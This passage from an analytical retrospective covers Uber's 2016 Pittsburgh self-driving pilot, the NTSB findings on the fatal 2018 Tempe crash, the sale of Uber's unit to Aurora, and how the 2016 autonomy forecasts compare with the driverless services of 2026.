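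After the pause, the car could brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within two limits. Deceleration could not exceed 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), and it could not change faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Under the second limit, reaching the maximum deceleration from zero would take 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left when the system registered the emergency. The system was not designed to brake hard to make an unavoidable impact less severe. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the collision and, at most, began to slow the car gently. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg.

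(The board's preliminary report put the first detection at about 6 seconds and the emergency at 1.3 seconds. MIT Technology Review and others reported those earlier figures, which the final report replaced.)

The car also had Volvo's emergency braking, but Uber's design switched it off whenever the computer was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But in a separate test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a standard XC90 either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially.

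### What the safety driver was doing

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole drive. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at the time. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

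The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its safety drivers and a lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to watch a machine less closely when it seldom fails. It also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

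Uber had reason to expect its safety drivers to become complacent. A Quartz reporter's attention had lapsed during a single press ride in 2016, and Vasquez had driven this route in self-driving mode 73 times. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Every car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video unless someone had reported a possible violation. Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and no manager solely responsible for the safety of its road tests.

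The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to identify her or predict her path, and its braking rules relied on an attentive human. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, allow for people crossing away from crosswalks, and brake without the one-second pause. In Uber's simulation, a September 2018 version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is reasonable evidence that Uber had fixed those faults, but much weaker evidence that the car would cope with other situations its engineers had not expected.

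Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

### Pittsburgh after the crash

The day after Herzberg's death, Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere, including Pittsburgh. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state on 26 March. In May Uber closed the Tempe operation and said it would start again in Pittsburgh, Toronto and San Francisco after the investigation, according to MIT Technology Review.

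Uber had become less welcome in Pittsburgh by then. Mayor Peduto, who had talked of rolling out the red carpet, was complaining by spring 2017 that the company gave the city too little in return. Among other things, it had withdrawn its support for Pittsburgh's bid for a $50 million federal transport grant. When Uber announced in May 2018 that it was coming back, Peduto said he had learned of it from social media reports. He wanted the federal investigation finished first, and he asked Uber to keep its cars to 25 mph.

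Uber kept to the requested speed limit but did not wait for the NTSB's final report. On 20 December 2018, eleven months before the board adopted the report, the company resumed testing on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph. Each car had two employees again, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. A camera sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. According to the NTSB's operations report, Uber did not allow passengers.

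In November 2019, the loop was still the only place where Uber was testing on public roads. Uber resumed tests in San Francisco in March 2020, but it does not appear to have resumed public rides in Pittsburgh before it sold the unit.

### The sale to Aurora

In 2016 Kalanick said that Uber would have no business left without a self-driving car. On 7 December 2020 his successor as chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, agreed to sell Uber's whole self-driving unit to Aurora Innovation, a self-driving company founded in 2017, in exchange for shares. Uber also agreed to invest $400 million in Aurora. It expected to own about 26% of the company, or about 40% together with the unit's other investors and the employees who transferred to Aurora, according to Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020). The two companies also agreed to work together to bring self-driving cars to Uber's ride-hailing network.

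The deal valued Aurora at $10 billion, according to *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020). Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020), citing Reuters, puts the value of Uber's unit at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion the year before. That matches 40% of $10 billion, but the 40% includes the shares Uber bought for $400 million in cash. If the $10 billion also included that cash, the unit was worth closer to $3.6 billion. Uber later reported that the sale closed in January 2021.

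## The forecasts of 2016 and the record by December 2026

In 2016, Uber projected internally that its cars would stop needing safety drivers in 2020. It sold its self-driving unit in December 2020. The projections became public in March 2019 through filings from the Waymo lawsuit. Uber's officials had been much less specific at the Pittsburgh launch, where they would not give dates.

### Uber's internal projections

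Mind Matters' *Even Uber didn’t believe in Uber’s self-driving taxis* reproduces journalist Jeffrey Rothfeder's Fast Company summary of the projections. According to Rothfeder, Uber projected around May 2016 that it would have 13,000 self-driving vehicles by 2019. Four months later, at about the time it put its first four cars into service in Pittsburgh, it raised the number to more than 75,000. It also expected to drop safety drivers by 2020 and to have tens of thousands of driverless taxis in 13 of the largest cities in 2022.

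Accounts differ on the deadline for the 75,000 cars. Chesterton, in *Uber spent $28m per month on robo-taxis*, gives 2019, and Rothfeder's wording implies the same year. FreightWaves' *Uber planned on running 13,000 self-driving taxis by 2019* gives 2022. FreightWaves also describes an early 2016 presentation forecasting that self-driving cars would become profitable for Uber by 2018. Uber was spending $20 million a month on them at the time.

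It is unclear how seriously Uber took these numbers. Eric Meyhofer, who ran ATG, called them "hypothetical scenarios", and Rothfeder says the court files show that nobody at Uber had vetted them. Mind Matters concludes that Uber had no faith in its own forecasts. But Uber had a strong reason to disown them during the lawsuit, because Waymo was using these optimistic forecasts to calculate damages of $1.85 billion.

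Waymo's expert, Michael Wagner, had relied on a slide by an Uber executive, Nina Qi. According to the judge's order in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*, the slide estimated that buying Otto could speed up Uber's self-driving work by one to two years, and it valued that head start using Uber's internal "Rubicon" business model. Uber stood to pay more if the model looked realistic. Bratic (2017), an accountant Uber hired to reply, argued in *Rebuttal Expert Report of Walter Bratic* that Uber had never used the analysis behind the slide and that its assumptions had since proved wrong. He put the damages at no more than $605,000. The projections were probably part of a business case rather than a production plan, since Uber was expecting 100 Volvos by the end of 2016, not thousands.

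Uber said publicly that human drivers and self-driving cars would work side by side, and Kalanick and Levandowski predicted such a mix in their launch statement. The internal figure of 75,000 cars doesn't strictly contradict this, since it would have been one car for every 20 of Uber's 1.5 million drivers, although a car that runs all day could do the work of several part-time drivers. But Uber's public statements left out the likely effect on those drivers. In 2019 Uber warned investors that its self-driving strategy "may reduce the need for drivers" and so make them more dissatisfied, according to Bergen (2019).

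HuffPost says that Kalanick promised in 2016 to get rid of human drivers within four years. That claim fits badly with the launch statement and may be a garbled version of the internal target for 2020, which concerned only safety drivers.

### Lyft, Ford and Volvo

John Zimmer, co-founder and president of Uber's rival Lyft, published a bolder forecast on 18 September 2016, four days after the Pittsburgh launch. He wrote that within five years "a fully autonomous fleet of cars will provide the majority of ..." (quoted in Pushing Pixels, *Hindsight 2021*, 2021). Kokalitcheva (2016) reported in *Lyft's President Says Car Ownership Will 'All But End' in U.S. Cities* that he also expected Lyft to have no human drivers by 2025 and private car ownership to "all but end" in major US cities by then. General Motors had invested $500 million in Lyft that year and was developing self-driving cars with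 it, so Zimmer was also promoting a product.

He described more modest first steps. The cars would start at about 25 mph in limited areas and stay off the road in bad weather, Krisher (2016) reports in *Exec*.

Ford predicted in 2016 that it would mass-produce driverless cars without steering wheels or pedals in 2021, according to a list of missed deadlines on techyes. Chafkin reported in August 2016 that Volvo and Uber had agreed to spend $300 million on a fully autonomous car that would also be ready for the road by 2021.

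### The cautious forecasts

In September 2016, some industry executives expected fully autonomous cars within five years and others thought they were decades away, according to Toh. Andrew Moore, dean of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science, told Reuters it would take at least another decade of research and development to put a significant number of truly autonomous cars on the road. Moore thought that success would make travel safer and save energy, but he didn't think Uber had it "in the bag".

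Timothy Carone, a professor at Notre Dame, gave an answer similar to Zimmer's. He told the Associated Press that the technology for cars to carry passengers without a driver would probably not be ready for at least a decade. He expected remote operators, each monitoring many cars, to take control when a car met something it could not handle.

Several other researchers spoke to MIT Technology Review that autumn but gave no dates. Raj Rajkumar, who ran a Carnegie Mellon lab funded by General Motors, said it would take "a long time" to remove the driver and that people should "mute their expectations". He pointed out that Uber made most of its money in cities and suburbs, where unexpected situations come up more often.

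William Whittaker, who had led Carnegie Mellon's work on robot vehicles since the 1980s, said the unsolved part was the "edge cases", rare situations the car has not been prepared for. Progress on that part had been slow. In 1995, the university's researchers sent a minivan across the country, and it drove itself about 98% of the time, mostly on easy highways. Researchers in the field had been working on the rest ever since.

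Herman Herman, director of the National Robotics Engineering Center, worried that with hundreds of cars on the road, their laser scanners might interfere with one another. Engineers also still had to work out how to verify that such a system was safe. David Keith, who studied innovation in the car industry at MIT, said the technology was "still quite a way away, realistically". He thought Uber risked being beaten to market, and that bad crashes could bring a regulatory crackdown and put people off.

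### Driverless services at the end of 2026

Waymo is the clear leader in the United States. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By late October it was in 15. In November it filed safety recalls covering 4,488 vehicles, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch.

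The company gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week. It announced that number in March 2026 and was still using it on 17 November. FutureSearch estimates the current total at 550,000 to 700,000, partly because Waymo's driverless mileage rose from about 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter to 6 million in late November. (Uber's test fleet took a year to drive its first million. At Waymo's current rate, that takes about 28 hours.)

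But more miles don't necessarily mean more rides. In California, Waymo drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of the distance. September was still a record month in the state, with about 357,000 rides a week, 50% more than a year earlier. These figures come from the state's regulator, so they are more reliable than the national estimate.

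On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways, and within a week the company had suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. Later that month, storms stopped its Bay Area service for two days. There is also no sign of the profits Uber once projected for 2018. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo, along with other businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

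### How the forecasts came out

| Forecast made in 2016 | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, internal: 13,000 self-driving vehicles, later 75,000 | 2019 (2022 for the 75,000 in one account) | Missed. In November 2019 Uber was testing on a single one-mile loop |
| Uber, internal: no safety drivers | 2020 | Missed. Uber sold the unit that December |
| Uber, internal: driverless taxis in 13 cities | 2022 | Missed. Waymo passed 13 cities in 2026 |
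| Zimmer: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Missed |
| Zimmer: no human Lyft drivers, and private car ownership nearly gone from major US cities | 2025 | Missed on both counts |
| Ford: mass-produced cars without steering wheels or pedals | 2021 | Missed |
| Volvo and Uber: a fully autonomous car ready for the road | 2021 | Missed |
| Moore: no significant number of truly autonomous cars for at least a decade | 2026 or later | About right, depending on what counts as significant |
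| Carone: technology not ready for at least a decade | 2026 or later | Somewhat too cautious |
| Rajkumar: a long time before the driver can go | None | Right, but vague |
| Whittaker: edge cases unsolved | None | Right |
| Keith: quite a way away, with a risk of crashes and a crackdown | None | Right |

Uber's projections were too high by more than poor management at Uber can explain. Waymo had a long head start and far more money, but seven years after Uber's deadline it has about a third of the 13,000 vehicles in the first projection and 6% of the 75,000 in the second.

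The cautious forecasters did much better, but they had an easier task, because a forecast without a deadline is hard to prove wrong. "A long time" would have suited almost any outcome except the one Zimmer predicted. Moore and Carone took more of a risk. Waymo was giving 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, eight and a half years after they spoke. That counts against Carone, whose forecast was about whether the technology would be ready. It counts less against Moore, whose forecast was about the number of cars, because a few thousand cars are significant in San Francisco but hardly in the country as a whole.

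Carone was closer on remote help. Waymo's remote staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, about four times per 100 rides, or once every 206 miles. Carone had imagined a larger role, with operators taking over the driving as military drone pilots do. Some of the edge cases Whittaker described remain, and some of the people who deal with them now work outside the car.

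Herman worried about many laser scanners operating close together, but Waymo has still been able to run thousands of cars. His question about verifying their safety is still open, given the recalls and the freeway ban. Keith's warnings closely match Uber's own history, including the death in Tempe and Waymo's lead.

Companies are still making ambitious forecasts. Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The November recalls covered 4,488 cars, so the 2026 fleet target looks out of reach. Waymo's target of a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026 also looks out of reach.

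### Uber's return through partners

Uber now offers rides in self-driving cars that other companies operate or equip. Waymo's cars are available on Uber's app in Austin and Atlanta, but that arrangement is ending, and Waymo will launch its own app in both cities in January 2028 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*). Waymo rides left the Uber app in Phoenix in June 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Uber is no longer offering Waymo rides in Phoenix*). Kalanick said in 2016 that he feared a rival like this, with driverless cars and no need for Uber.

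Las Vegas is the first US city where Uber customers can get driverless cars from two partners. Amazon-owned Zoox joined the app there in November 2026. Broderick (2026) reports in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* that Motional, which is majority-owned by Hyundai, began carrying Uber customers on 2 December with nobody at the wheel. Motional's cars had been on the app since March with a person in the driver's seat. They serve the Strip, Downtown and a shopping district but not the airport, and the fleet is starting small, according to Modern Robotics' *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026). Riders who get a Motional car can switch to a human driver.

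Uber's London service looks more like its Pittsburgh pilot in 2016. Uber and the British company Wayve introduced 15 self-driving Ford Mustang Mach-Es there in September 2026. London's regulators require a supervisor on board, according to CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026). Wayve (2026) advertises the service as the UK's first autonomous ride-hailing service but calls the rides "supervised".

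On 24 November Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the software company Nuro announced that they had begun driverless tests south of San Francisco, in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. Employees will ride first, and the companies plan to open the service to the public in early 2027, according to *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). They plan a fleet of at least 35,000 vehicles. A separate deal with the carmaker Rivian could add up to 50,000, for a total of 85,000, more than the 75,000 in Uber's old projection. The companies have cars and shares to sell, and the record of that earlier projection is a good reason to withhold judgment until the vehicles are in service.

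Consumer Watchdog wrote *Uber License to Kill* (2026) to defeat an initiative Uber was backing. It warns that the initiative would let Uber expand its robotaxis without fear of liability for negligence, and it quotes Senator Ed Markey, who called remote staff abroad "trans-Atlantic backseat drivers". It is fair to ask who pays when a remote worker makes a mistake, but the group's description of the initiative is an opponent's.

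### Pittsburgh in 2026

Pittsburgh still had no driverless ride service in September 2026, ten years after Uber's launch. Waymo was testing there with safety drivers and did not yet have state permission to run cars without them, according to WPXI's *Waymo’s autonomous vehicles now making their way around Pittsburgh* (2026). The company hoped to start a commercial service soon.

Euan Guttridge, a senior director at Waymo, told the station that the company enters a city by mapping an area, in this case downtown and slightly beyond, and driving many hundreds of thousands of test miles. It then admits "trusted testers", followed by the general public. Uber had invited customers into its cars while the software still needed help every few miles. Andy Ramage, a Pittsburgh-area resident who sees the Waymos almost every day, found them cool but also "dystopian and a little bit scary".

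### Later judgements of the pilot

Most later verdicts concern Uber's self-driving programme as a whole, and they are harsh. When Uber sold the unit, Peers wrote in *Uber’s Costly Exit From Self-Driving Car Business* that the company had spent five years and $2.5 billion on a car that could not go more than half a mile without a problem. In March 2017 the cars had averaged 0.8 miles per intervention, but the lower figure doesn't prove that they had got worse, because a "problem" need not be an intervention. It does support the view that the pilot was a demonstration held well before the technology was ready.

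Uber's failure was poor evidence about what a better-prepared company could do, and some critics drew too much from it. Brendan Dixon, who wrote the Mind Matters article after the court files came out, thought an automated system safer and more efficient than human drivers might be possible "one day, far off in the mists", and that self-driving cars were "nowhere close". About six years later, Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week.

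The case that Uber moved too fast is stronger. Maxwell's November 2026 retrospective in SFist is mostly about Uber's troubles in San Francisco and Tempe, and its headline calls the San Francisco launch a "debacle". It doesn't mention Pittsburgh, despite the pilot's claim to a public first. SFist is a San Francisco news site, so the omission is weak evidence of how people elsewhere remember the pilot.

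Uber brought jobs and money to Pittsburgh's robotics industry, which existed long before the company arrived. Carnegie Mellon's six-wheeled robot, Terregator, was driving around campus in 1984, and the university's NavLab van followed two years later. In 2007 its robot car Boss won an urban driving contest run by the US Defense Department's research agency. Uber hired people with that experience and many others. Its unit had about 1,200 employees by the time of the sale, many of them in Pittsburgh, while Aurora had roughly 600, according to Chapman and Hull.
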